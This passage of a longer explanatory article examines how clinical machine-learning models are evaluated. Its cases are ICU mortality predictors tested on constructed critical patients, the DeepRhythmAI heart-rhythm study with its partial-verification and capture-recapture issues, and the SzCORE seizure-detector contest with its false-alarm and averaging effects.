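| AUROC, ordinary test patients | lower | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Recall, one critical vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Recall, several critical vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The AUROCs come from earlier training runs, so they indicate how such models perform but are not the scores of the exact models that Pias and colleagues tested. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports recall for ordinary patients. Its LSTM for this task had an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 85%, while a program that predicted survival for everyone would have had an accuracy of about 87%. The LSTM's recall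 was 61% for deaths overall and 50% for deaths among Black patients. The recall of 37.8% on constructed patients is therefore a drop from about 61%, and the model already missed many deaths in the ordinary test set.

The models missed different abnormalities. The channel-wise LSTM barely responded to most single abnormalities. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, its predicted risk rose from 0.01 to only 0.08. The ordinary LSTM responded to low body temperature, fast breathing, and both very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but not to slow breathing, fever, low oxygen or abnormal glucose. Logistic regression recognised at most one end of each range as dangerous, because a linear model's predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a reading increases.

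More complex models did somewhat better. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded more strongly than the LSTM to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature, but it still missed critically slow breathing and high fever. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, responded to most vital signs, while two other tree-based methods hardly responded even though they scored well on ordinary tests.

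Every patient in the critical tests is labeled "death", so the percentages don't penalize false alarms, and a model that flagged everyone would score 100%. Anyone using these tests to choose a model would also need its specificity on ordinary patients, which was 88% for the LSTM of Afrose and colleagues.

### Where the 66% comes from

The study's best-known finding is that the models failed to recognise 66% of "injuries". The article's main text does not derive this number, and none of the obvious calculations produces it.

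The six recall figures in the table average 36.5%, which Pias and colleagues report as the average for patients whose vital signs stay critical throughout, so the models missed 63.5%. Counting only the cases with a single abnormal vital sign, they missed 67.4%. Weighting by the number of constructed patients lowers the share missed to about 60%, because most of those patients have several abnormal signs. For the deteriorating patients, the three models together gave 36 verdicts and missed 20, or 56%. Elsewhere the article uses "injury" only for the coma-scale patients, so the calculation may include them too.

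Whatever its exact basis, the figure is an average over models and constructed records. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), presents it as a forecast that "66 percent of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed" if current models went into use. The study cannot support this forecast, which would require data on how often each kind of critical patient appears in a hospital. The mix of patients in the constructed set reflects only how many variations the researchers generated.

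### Resampling and reweighting

Only 13.2% of the stays end in death, so an obvious remedy is to give those stays more influence in training. Pias and colleagues tried two resampling methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, which generate artificial death cases from real ones until the classes are balanced. They also tried reweighting, which increases the penalty for errors on deaths.

None of these methods helped much. After SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risk for patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly in the other tests. With reweighting, the model responded slightly better to low systolic pressure when trained on eICU, a second intensive-care database, but worse when trained on MIMIC-III.

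Resampling can still raise recall on ordinary patients. Afrose and colleagues duplicated the records of patients who died, one demographic group at a time, and trained a separate model for each group. This raised recall for deaths by 6% to 38% in the groups they compared. But copying or blending existing records adds little information about readings that hardly any of those patients had. Pias and colleagues conclude that such rebalancing cannot cover every way of being critically ill, and that developers should build medical knowledge into the system directly.

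### Would the constructed patients have died?

All these recall figures assume that the constructed patients are correctly labeled "death". Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 records, including those of the 12 deteriorating patients. For the rest, the researchers inferred the label from published ranges for healthy people. These ranges can show that a reading is abnormal, but not that the patient will probably die.

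The number of records also overstates the variety of patients. The researchers generated all the vital-sign cases from five people, so the cases cover many possible readings but few combinations of age, illness and treatment. The method also spaces values evenly across the observed range, so a very rare reading counts as much as a common one. To test a model of breast cancer survival, for example, the researchers varied tumour size from 0 to 986 millimetres, almost a metre, and 95% of the resulting cases fell in the category above 50 millimetres.

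Some of the intensive-care patients are implausible too. Vital signs affect one another, so a person whose oxygen saturation stays dangerously low for two days would rarely keep a normal heart rate and breathing rate. A record becomes impossible if systolic pressure falls below a diastolic pressure held at its healthy value, because systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. Staff would also normally treat a severe abnormality long before 48 hours had passed.

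Hospital data also give reason to doubt the labels for single vital signs. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, used 942,887 sets of observations from a hospital in Portsmouth to study a British score that gives up to three points for each abnormal vital sign. Staff call a doctor when the total reaches five or any single sign scores three. When one sign scored three and all the others were normal, the odds of death within 24 hours were about a quarter (0.26) of those for a total of five. When the three points were spread over several milder abnormalities, the ratio was 0.20, which was not significantly different from 0.26.

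A model that gives a fairly low risk to a patient with one abnormal sign may therefore be right. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Portsmouth observations recorded single moments, mostly outside intensive care, and many of the constructed readings were more extreme than the score's cut-offs. Staff may also have saved patients whose abnormality was obvious, which would make a dangerous sign look harmless in the data. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a sufficiently extreme reading should bring help whatever the total score.

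Treatment also affects the mortality models' predictions. The models learn from patients whom doctors treated, so a low predicted risk can mean that similar patients usually survive with treatment. The prediction may be correct, but it is a poor basis for an alarm meant to alert doctors that a patient needs that treatment.

Pias and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. Using Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of values lie, they found that the cases with several abnormal signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. They call the poor results "somewhat expected" for this reason, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such patients could arrive in a real hospital. This argument is persuasive for a patient with several failing vital signs and for the 12 deteriorating patients whom doctors reviewed, but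 much weaker for a patient with one abnormal sign who is otherwise well.

As a stopgap, they suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that obviously critical patients never depend on the model. In the Portsmouth study, calling a doctor for any single extreme sign, as well as for a total score of five, would have raised calls from 220 to 307 a day and caught about one more death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive-care admission every 11 days.

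### Does predicted risk rise as a patient worsens?

A more modest test avoids most of these objections by checking only that the predicted risk does not fall when a patient gets worse in several ways and improves in none. It requires neither a threshold nor a claim that the patient will die.

Pias and colleagues constructed records with six abnormal vital signs from healthy seed records and compared each with its seed. When all six were critically high, the channel-wise LSTM raised the predicted risk in over 90% of cases and the ordinary LSTM in two thirds. Logistic regression lowered it in every case. It had learned negative weights for 13 of the 17 measurements, including temperature. A negative weight for temperature may fit the training data if cold patients die more often than feverish ones, but it also lowers the predicted risk for a patient with a dangerous fever.

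The coma-scale tests showed similar reversals. The scale scores eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, with lower scores for worse responses. For a patient with full marks for eyes and speech, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a higher risk when the patient could move more, with a risk of 0.01 at a movement score of 1 and 0.58 at a score of 3. Such patients are unusual, since few people talk normally but make no movement, and this may be why the network's predictions for them were so erratic. Logistic regression, the worst model on several vital signs, did best here and gave every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3.

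Evidence from real patients also suggests that models with good average scores can fail to detect decline. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model to predict, hour by hour, whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.91. They plotted its predictions for 100 randomly chosen patients who died in intensive care. The predicted risk often rose days before death, but for many patients it rose only in the last few hours, and for a few it was still not high in the final hour.

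Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing: they change an input in a known way and check that the output moves in the right direction. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 such rules for intensive care. One is that predicted mortality should not fall when lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, rises above 4 mmol/L. In symbols, if φ(x) is the worsened version of record x, the model passes when

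f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − 0.01

where the 0.01 allows for trivial changes.

So far the researchers have tested the approach only on a small heart-disease dataset, with five rules and 61 test patients. Three models with AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.900 broke most of the rules often. When the researchers increased ST depression, a change in the heart tracing that suggests poor blood supply, the predicted risk fell in 77% to 87% of patients. Such a consistent reversal could mean that the models learned something medically wrong, but it would also appear if the dataset's "disease" and "no disease" labels were swapped, which the pilot does not rule out.

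The rules therefore need checking before anyone uses them to judge a model. Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three intensive-care doctors review each rule, and to revise or drop any on which fewer than 80% agree. They also plan to use data from real MIMIC-III patients to test whether risk moves in the direction each rule specifies.

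## Heart-rhythm monitoring: dangerous arrhythmias checked by cardiologist panels

People can also be right about almost every patient and still miss many of those in danger. When researchers compared DeepRhythmAI, a program that analyzes long heart tracings, with technicians who had read the same ones, the technicians were slightly more accurate but missed about a fifth of the dangerous rhythms. The model missed between 1% and 2%, although the study could count only the rhythms that the model or the technicians had found.

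The tracings were ambulatory electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity during patients' daily lives, sometimes for weeks. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, and a dangerous rhythm may last only seconds. Technicians usually review the recording using software and select episodes for a doctor. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model could do this job alone. Nobody would then look at the parts the model didn't select, so an arrhythmia (an abnormal rhythm) that it missed might never be found.

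### From 14,606 recordings to 5,235 strips

The recordings lasted 14 days on average and came from 14,606 US patients whose doctors had sent them for monitoring between 2016 and 2019, often because of palpitations, fainting or dizziness. Each recording had been labelled beat by beat by one of 167 certified technicians as part of normal care. The researchers then ran the model on the same raw signals, none of which had been in its training data.

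To find out who was right, they needed a reference standard. Cardiologists could not label 211,010 days of tracing, so a computer program picked out short strips for them:

1. It searched the recordings in random order for each type of rhythm.
2. Where the model, the technician or both had marked that rhythm, it cut out a 34-second strip, taking at most one per reader and rhythm from each patient.
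3. It stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings.

This produced 5,235 usable strips, 2,236 of them for critical arrhythmias. The others contained less serious arrhythmias, normal or slow rhythms, or noise, so the cardiologists could not assume that a strip showed something dangerous.

Seventeen panels of three, each with at least two board-certified cardiologists, labelled the strips. Panel members did not know why the program had chosen a strip or how the model and the technician had labelled it. Each member labelled every beat alone, and the panel then discussed any beat on which they differed until they agreed. In a blog post with the same title as the article, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) put the total effort at more than 1,500 hours. The strips total about 49 hours of tracing, compared with 336 hours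 in a single 14-day recording.

The panels did see one part of the model's output, the marks showing where each heartbeat fell, and could correct them. This probably gave the model little advantage, because 98% of its marks for the beats involved in the technicians' misses matched those from the technicians' software.

Rare arrhythmias were much more common among the strips than among patients, so the researchers weighted the results back to the whole population, using the number of recordings the program had searched for each rhythm. If it searched 2,000 recordings for a common arrhythmia and the panels confirmed 300 cases, the rate would be 150 per 1,000 patients. If it had to search all 14,606 recordings to find 300 cases of a rarer one, the rate would be about 21 per 1,000.

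### What counts as a miss

Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues counted an arrhythmia as missed only if the model or technician did not mark it anywhere in the recording and the other had found it. They argue that finding only five of a patient's seven episodes leads to the same diagnosis and treatment as finding all seven. This is reasonable for a report that a doctor reads after the monitoring ends.

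The rule produces higher recall than counting episodes would. If a reader has a 70% chance of catching each episode and the patient has three, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, provided the misses are independent. The rule also does not penalize delay, so a reader who first notices the arrhythmia on day 13 gets full credit. The recall figures therefore do not show how well the model would work as a live alarm, although the researchers suggest it could report in near real time.

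### Accuracy and recall by arrhythmia

Five arrhythmias counted as critical in the study. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver, which raises the risk of stroke. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers, and ventricular tachycardia is one that starts in them. Asystole is a pause in the heartbeat, which had to last at least 3.5 seconds to count in this study. In third-degree heart block, no electrical signals pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones.

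| | Patients per 1,000 | Accuracy, technicians | Accuracy, model | Recall, technicians | Recall, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 126 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 59 | 96.1% | 97.4% | 62.9% | 97.3% |
| Asystole | 29 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Third-degree heart block | 8 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 52.6% | 96.4% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 7 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
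| Overall average | | 98.4% | 98.1% | 80.3% | 98.6% |

The technicians missed 44.3 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the model 3.2, a ratio of about 14. A second ratio in the article, 17, comes from a separate count that excludes cases where a reader mistook one critical arrhythmia for another.

Accuracy hides this difference because each arrhythmia affected only about 4.6% of patients on average. At that prevalence, the model's 18-point lead in recall raises its accuracy by about 0.8 points relative to the technicians, while its lower specificity (98.1%, against their 99.2%) reduces it by about 1.0 point.

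Third-degree heart block is the clearest case. Among 1,000 patients, about eight had it. The technicians found about four of them, missed the other four and raised one false alarm, for a total of about five errors. The model missed fewer than one patient but raised seven false alarms, so its accuracy was lower. A technician who never reported third-degree block would have been right about 99.2% of patients.

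The technicians' overall recall of 80.3% is also higher than their recall on most of the individual arrhythmias, because atrial fibrillation, which they recognised best, accounts for over half of the cases. If all five arrhythmias counted equally, their average recall would be 70%.

Johnson and colleagues consider the model safe to use alone partly because of its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the arrhythmia. They compare its negative predictive value of 99.9% and precision of 71.3% with benchmarks of 99% and 70%, which guidelines recommend for a blood test that rules out serious heart problems. But negative predictive value, like accuracy, is high for almost any reader when the event is rare. The technicians would also meet both benchmarks, with 99.1% and 82.7%, despite missing a fifth of the critical arrhythmias. The model meets the precision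 benchmark only on average, since its precision was below 70% for three of the five arrhythmias.

### The cost in false alarms

The model found more arrhythmias partly because it flagged more patients. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) proposes measuring this trade-off as the number of extra false alarms for each extra true case. The last column of the table gives this number, calculated from the published rates.

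| | Precision, technicians | Precision, model | False alarms per 1,000 patients, technicians | False alarms per 1,000 patients, model | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 88.9% | 82.3% | 14.3 | 26.7 | 1.3 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 65.8% | 70.6% | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.3 |
| Asystole | 91.2% | 65.7% | 2.1 | 15.4 | 2.1 |
| Third-degree heart block | 76.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
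| Ventricular tachycardia | 67.7% | 27.2% | 2.2 | 17.7 | about 8 |

For supraventricular tachycardia, the model found 23 more cases per 1,000 patients and raised only six more false alarms. For ventricular tachycardia, it found two more cases per 1,000 patients but raised about 15 more false alarms, and nearly three quarters of its alarms for this arrhythmia were false.

Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues tolerated some extra false alarms because a cardiologist can correct them when reading the report, whereas nobody may ever discover a missed arrhythmia. Reading eight extra strips seems worthwhile to find one more patient with ventricular tachycardia, which can lead to cardiac arrest. But doctors would have to reject the false alarms, which Johnson and colleagues estimate at one for every six recordings with the model and one for every 14 with technicians.

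A hospital choosing by F1 score would make the opposite choice for this arrhythmia, preferring the technicians (66.0%) to the model (42.6%) even though the technicians missed a third of the patients. The technicians score higher because F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss.

### Arrhythmias that both readers missed

The study's main weakness is that the program selected a strip for an arrhythmia only if the model or the technician had marked one. This saves a great deal of work but leaves out any arrhythmia that both missed. Statisticians call this partial verification, meaning that only some patients, usually those with a positive result, get the test that establishes the truth. Walter (1999), in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results*, describes it as the usual practice in studies of screening tests.

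Let a be the number of cases that both readers found, b the number that only the model found, c the number that only the technicians found, and x the unknown number that neither found. The model's true recall is

(a + b) ÷ (a + b + c + x)

but the study can calculate only

(a + b) ÷ (a + b + c)

The published recall is therefore too high if x is more than zero, and so is the technicians' recall. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this.

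It also means that a miss by the model is found only if a technician caught the arrhythmia. The model's recall was 100% for asystole and for five of the seven less serious arrhythmias in the results, including second-degree heart block, for which the technicians' recall was only 38.6%. A recall of 100% means that the technicians found no patient whom the model had missed, and less careful technicians would have made that result more likely. The published confidence interval for asystole, from 100% to 100%, is not reassuring either, because it comes from repeatedly resampling data that contain no misses.

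The ratio of the two recalls is safer because it equals (a + b) ÷ (a + c), which doesn't depend on x, the number of critical arrhythmias that both the model and the technicians missed. Chock and colleagues show that this design can estimate the ratio without bias. The published averages give a ratio of 98.6 ÷ 80.3, or 1.23, so the model found about 23% more of the critical arrhythmias than the technicians did.

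The claim that technicians missed 14 times as many is less certain, because that ratio is (b + x) ÷ (c + x), which falls quickly as x grows.

### Estimating the hidden misses

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count wild animals, and they solve it with a method called capture–recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish, tag them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch have tags, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 250. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many cases of a disease are in neither of two registers, as in *Hepatitis A surveillance*.

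The two readers can stand in for the two catches. For every 100 critical arrhythmias that at least one of them found, the model found 98.6 and the technicians 80.3. Both must have found 98.6 + 80.3 − 100 = 78.9, so the model alone found 19.7 and the technicians alone 1.4. Of the 80.3 that the technicians found, the model also found 78.9, or 98.3%. If the technicians' finds are a fair sample of all the arrhythmias, then 98.3% estimates the model's true recall. The estimated number that neither found is

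x = b × c ÷ a = 19.7 × 1.4 ÷ 78.9 = 0.35

This suggests the published recall was almost right. The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses averages over five different arrhythmias. For third-degree block alone, the same steps give x = 3.5 and lower the model's recall from 96.4% to 93.2%. The correction is larger because the technicians missed many of these cases, which made them a poor check on the model.

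The method assumes that the two readers' misses are independent, meaning that each reader is no more likely to miss an arrhythmia if the other missed it. If both tend to miss the same ones, the estimate of x is too low. Böhning and Patilea studied this design, in which only people with a positive result get a full evaluation, in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (2008). They found that the data often do not support independence.

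An example from bowel cancer shows that the estimate can miss cases. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on patients who took the same stool test twice. Hospital records showed that ten had cancer. The first test detected nine of them, and the second detected eight of those nine. Capture–recapture would estimate the total as 9 × 8 ÷ 8 = 9, implying that no cancer had escaped both tests, but both had missed the tenth. Ten cancers is a very small sample, and repeating one test probably produces more shared misses than using two different readers, but the formula cannot detect shared misses.

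There is reason to expect the model and the technicians to miss some of the same arrhythmias in heart tracings too. Both read the same two-lead signal, so noise or a loose electrode could hide an arrhythmia from both. Technicians also curated the data the company used to train the model, which may have passed on some of their blind spots. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* summarises an earlier study by Hannun and colleagues in which a different network's errors closely resembled those of cardiologists.

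The next table shows what the published averages would become for different numbers of shared misses. The first row is uncorrected, the second is based on an assumption of independence, and the last two are invented.

| Missed by both, per 100 found | Recall, model | Recall, technicians | Technicians' misses ÷ model's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 80.3% | 14 |
| 0.35 | 98.3% | 80.0% | 11 |
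| 10 | 89.6% | 73.0% | 2.6 |
| 25 | 78.9% | 64.2% | 1.7 |

The study's data cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Böhning and Patilea offer estimates that allow for shared misses, but these instead assume that the two tests are associated in the same way in people with and without the disease.

More evidence would have to come from recordings that both readers had cleared. Checking random strips would be nearly useless, since a 14-day recording contains about 35,600 strips of 34 seconds and the arrhythmia might appear in only one or two. It would be more practical to run a third program, built differently and trained on other data, and send whatever it flagged to the panels. This could reveal some of the arrhythmias that both readers missed, but not those that the third program missed too. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes this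 limit for any number of sources.

### How fair was the comparison with technicians?

The technicians had the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring. But they were at a disadvantage in other respects, because they read the recordings during ordinary working hours and used software that compared the shapes of heartbeats against templates. US regulators had approved this software, but it was an older type than the neural networks in DeepRhythmAI. Johnson and colleagues accept that technicians with a different program might have done better. The study compares the model with a particular combination of people and software, so it does not isolate human skill or show how technicians would perform with the model's help.

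Johnson and colleagues also suggest that fatigue and information overload contributed to the misses. They cite the technicians' risk of a miss, which was 7.8 times the model's in recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times in recordings of eight days or more. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the rule for counting misses could produce the same trend without any fatigue. For example, if technicians miss 40% of single episodes and the model misses 10%, the ratio is four. For a patient with two episodes, if the misses are independent, the technicians miss both 16% of the time and the model 1%, a ratio of 16. Longer recordings tend to contain more episodes, so the ratio would rise even if the technicians stayed equally alert.

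The model and the technicians also worked at different levels of specificity, so some of the model's higher recall may reflect only a greater tendency to raise an alarm. Hannun and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their network's specificity to the cardiologists' average before comparing recall. The network's recall was higher for every type of rhythm. Its average F1 score was also higher, at 0.837 compared with 0.780 for the cardiologists. However, Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026), in *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, caution that these figures come from an internal test set and lack confidence intervals.

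### The maker's role and later evidence

Medicalgorithmics, a Polish company, makes both DeepRhythmAI and the device that recorded the tracings. According to the article's disclosures, the company also supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analyses, and paid consulting fees to Johnson, the principal investigator. Current and former employees wrote the program that selected the strips, and one employee ran the analyses with Johnson. These disclosures do not support the description on the company's product page, *DRAI (DeepRhythmAI)*, of the model's performance as "independently proven" by this study.

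The article is also inconsistent about who designed the study. Its acknowledgements say Johnson designed it independently before receiving any fees, but its contributions list names three current or former employees as fellow designers. As safeguards, the steering committee included no employees, the analysis followed a plan set in advance, and the panels did not know which reader had flagged a strip. But the model's code is secret, and the company will not share the data with anyone whose request involves a commercial interest, so a competitor could not check the results.

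In a later analysis of the same 14,606 patients, *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings* (Johnson, McIntyre and colleagues, 2025), the same group asked whether the additional arrhythmias the model found were relevant to the reason for monitoring. Among patients monitored for fainting or dizziness, recall for relevant arrhythmias was 99.4% for the model and 54.6% for the technicians. Among those monitored for a suspected fast rhythm or after a stroke, it was 99.5% for the model and 67.9% for the technicians. The technicians' figures are lower than their 80.3% in the main study partly because this analysis included less serious arrhythmias, which they missed more often.

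This answers the objection that the model might mostly find things that don't interest the doctor who ordered the test. It uses the same recordings, so it is not a replication and has the same problem of shared misses. No independent group appears to have repeated the study, and nobody has shown that the results hold for other recording devices, including the single-lead monitors that are becoming more common.

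## Epileptic seizures: 28 detectors on one sealed set of recordings

Seizure detectors have had a more independent test than DeepRhythmAI, whose maker helped run the study that tested it. In 2025, organisers at the Swiss university EPFL ran 28 detectors on recordings that the developers had never seen. The winner found an average of 37% of each patient's seizures, and most detectors scored far below their developers' own figures.

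The programs look for epileptic seizures in an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals record some patients for days, and specialists then read the traces by eye. A reliable detector could shorten the reading or alert a nurse during a seizure.

*SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 4,360 hours of recordings came from 65 patients at the Danish Epilepsy Centre. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion, much as the cardiologist panels did. They identified 398 seizures. Nineteen individuals or teams submitted 30 finished programs, some of them variants of one another, and the organisers managed to run 28.

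Every patient had at least one seizure visible on the EEG. The contest therefore did not measure how the detectors perform on patients whose seizures leave no visible trace, or on patients who have no seizures during their stay, for whom every alarm would be false.

### Accuracy per second

Seizures take up so little of the recordings that almost any detector would look excellent if it were scored on whether it agreed with the experts second by second. The contest report gives no average seizure length, only a median of 48 seconds for the seizures that few detectors caught and 118 seconds for the easy ones. If all 398 seizures lasted 48 seconds, they would fill 0.12% of the recordings, and at 118 seconds they would fill 0.30%. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore agree with the experts between 99.7% and 99.9% of the time.

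The contest used a set of scoring rules called SzCORE (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), which reports recall, precision, F1 score and the number of false alarms per day. It deliberately leaves out accuracy and specificity. Both are close to 100% for almost any detector that isn't constantly sounding, if they are measured per second. They have no clear meaning when measured per event, because nobody can say how many "non-seizures" a quiet hour contains.

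### Scoring by event

SzCORE's event scoring treats each seizure as one thing to find, however long it lasts:

1. Merge seizures that are less than 90 seconds apart, and split any that last longer than five minutes. Do the same with the alarms.
2. Widen each seizure by 30 seconds at the start and 60 seconds at the end.
3. Count a seizure as found if an alarm overlaps the widened interval, however briefly.
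4. Count an alarm as false if it overlaps no widened seizure.

The tolerances exist because experts find it hard to say exactly when a seizure starts and stops, and because an early alarm does no harm. Seizures rarely follow each other within seconds, so two marks close together probably belong to one seizure. Dan, Pale and colleagues call the exact values "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to change them.

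An invented one-hour recording contains three seizures, many minutes apart, lasting 40, 240 and 30 seconds. Detector A sounds for 20 seconds, starting 10 seconds after the first seizure ends, then marks the last 230 seconds of the second and misses the third. Detector B marks the first and third seizures exactly and misses the second. Near the end of the hour, each detector gives two 10-second false alarms, with a gap of 50 seconds between them.

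| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| False alarms after merging | 1 | 1 |
| F1 score, by event | 67% | 67% |
| Recall, by second | 74% | 23% |
| F1 score, by second | 79% | 35% |
| Recall, time-aligned | 32% | 67% |

The detectors do equally well when scored by event. A gets full credit for the first seizure because its alarm falls within the 60-second tolerance. A does far better when scored second by second, because the long seizure accounts for 240 of the 310 seconds of seizure.

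*Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) describes overlap scoring as very permissive and warns that scoring by time can give too much weight to single long events. The last row uses the paper's compromise, time-aligned scoring, which weights every seizure equally and gives credit for the share of each seizure that the detector marked. A then earns 230/240 for the second seizure and nothing for the first and third, and B scores higher.

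Which score is best depends on what the detector is for. A doctor counting a patient's seizures can use either detector, since a late mark still leads to the right place in the recording. But A's first alarm doesn't help a nurse who has to reach the patient during the seizure.

### False alarms per day

The winner, SeizureTransformer, had an F1 score of 32%, with a recall of 37% and 1.34 false alarms a day. Another entrant, STORM, had a recall of 99% but raised 290 false alarms a day. A detector that sounded continuously would perform about as well, because the rules split a continuous alarm into five-minute pieces, or 288 a day. On a ward with ten patients, staff would face about 13 false alarms a day from SeizureTransformer and 2,900 from STORM.

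False alarms matter for safety as well as convenience. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a systematic review, warns of alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. Clinicians have suggested 75% recall at one false alarm a day as a target for a usable detector. In the contest, every program with at least 75% recall raised more than 80 false alarms a day.

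The entrants' results differ partly because they set different thresholds. One team submitted the same model, S4Seizure, at three thresholds. The strictest gave a recall of 30% with 2 false alarms a day, the next 49% with 7, and the most lenient 56% with 13. The strictest version had the highest F1 score.

The patients had about 2.2 seizures per day of recording, so moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one detects roughly 0.4 more seizures and adds five false alarms a day, or about 12 false alarms for each extra seizure. That could be worthwhile for a specialist who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but not for a nurse who has to run to the bedside each time.

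An earlier contest, Neureka, made this trade-off explicit. According to the review, its score was a detector's recall minus 2.5 points for each false alarm a day and a further penalty for using more electrode channels. With those weights, the middle version of S4Seizure would beat the strictest one, even though the strictest has the higher F1. Both scores involve a choice about how much a false alarm should count. In F1 the amount depends on how common seizures are, whereas Neureka's organisers fixed it in advance.

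Dan and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may want higher recall than the winning detector offers, and say clinicians should be able to adjust the threshold themselves. Commercial detectors, tested on a different but comparable dataset, had recalls of 68% to 81% and more false alarms. The best F1 score among the commercial results the paper cites was 44.1%, though the scoring was slightly more lenient.

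### Averaging by patient

The contest calculated each score separately for every patient and then averaged the results, rather than pooling all the seizures. Suppose a detector finds all 20 seizures in one patient and misses the only seizure in another. Pooled recall is 95%, but average recall is 50%. Pooling lets a patient with many similar seizures dominate the result, while averaging gives a missed seizure great weight if it was the patient's only one. The average is usually more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a detector will work on its next patient.

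If a detector flags nothing during a patient's stay, its precision is zero divided by zero, so that patient has no F1 score to average unless the evaluator counts it as zero. This probably explains why the winner's F1 score was 43% in the first version of the contest report and 32% in the final version, written for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

| | Recall | False alarms per day | F1, first version | F1, final version |
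|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 37% | 1.34 | 43% | 32% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 14 | 31% | 30% |
| zhu-transformer | 46% | 24 | 20% | 19% |
| SeizUnet | 16% | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| eventNet | 60% | 20 | 14% | 14% |
| Channel-adaptive | 6% | 1 | 14% | 7% |

The first version also gave the winner a precision of 45%. The harmonic mean of 37% and 45% is 41%, and the average of patients' F1 scores cannot be higher than that if all three averages cover the same patients. So the 43% must have been calculated without some patients. The other corrections fit this explanation, since scores fell most for detectors that raised few alarms and barely changed for those that raised many. Leaving out patients in whom a detector finds nothing means that those complete failures don't lower its score.

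Which detector ranks first also depends on the ranking method. In the final version, a statistical comparison by average rank puts HySEIZa v1 first and SeizureTransformer ninth, with no significant difference between them. HySEIZa v1 had a recall of 60% and 13 false alarms a day.

### The developers' own scores

Most entrants had already tested their own programs, often on part of the data they had collected for training. Channel-adaptive had a self-reported F1 score of 78%, but it scored 7% in the contest. Gradient Boost had a self-reported score of 72%, and its best version scored 7%. ConvNet's developers reported 80% to 90%, and it scored 2%. Only zhu-transformer and eegwavenet scored within the ranges their developers had reported, at 19% (range 11% to 51%) and 2% (range 2% to 31%). The winner had no self-reported score.

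Some of the detectors do fail on unfamiliar patients, but the F1 score would have fallen even if they had worked as well as before, because seizures were much rarer in the contest than in most public datasets. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested eventNet on two public collections that it had not trained on, and their figures let us separate these two causes. One collection comes from Temple University Hospital, which also supplied eventNet's training data, though from different patients. The other comes from Siena in Italy.

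| eventNet | Temple | Siena | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures per day of recording | 64 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Recall | 64% | 55% | 60% |
| False alarms per day | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| F1 score | 71% | 46% | 14% |

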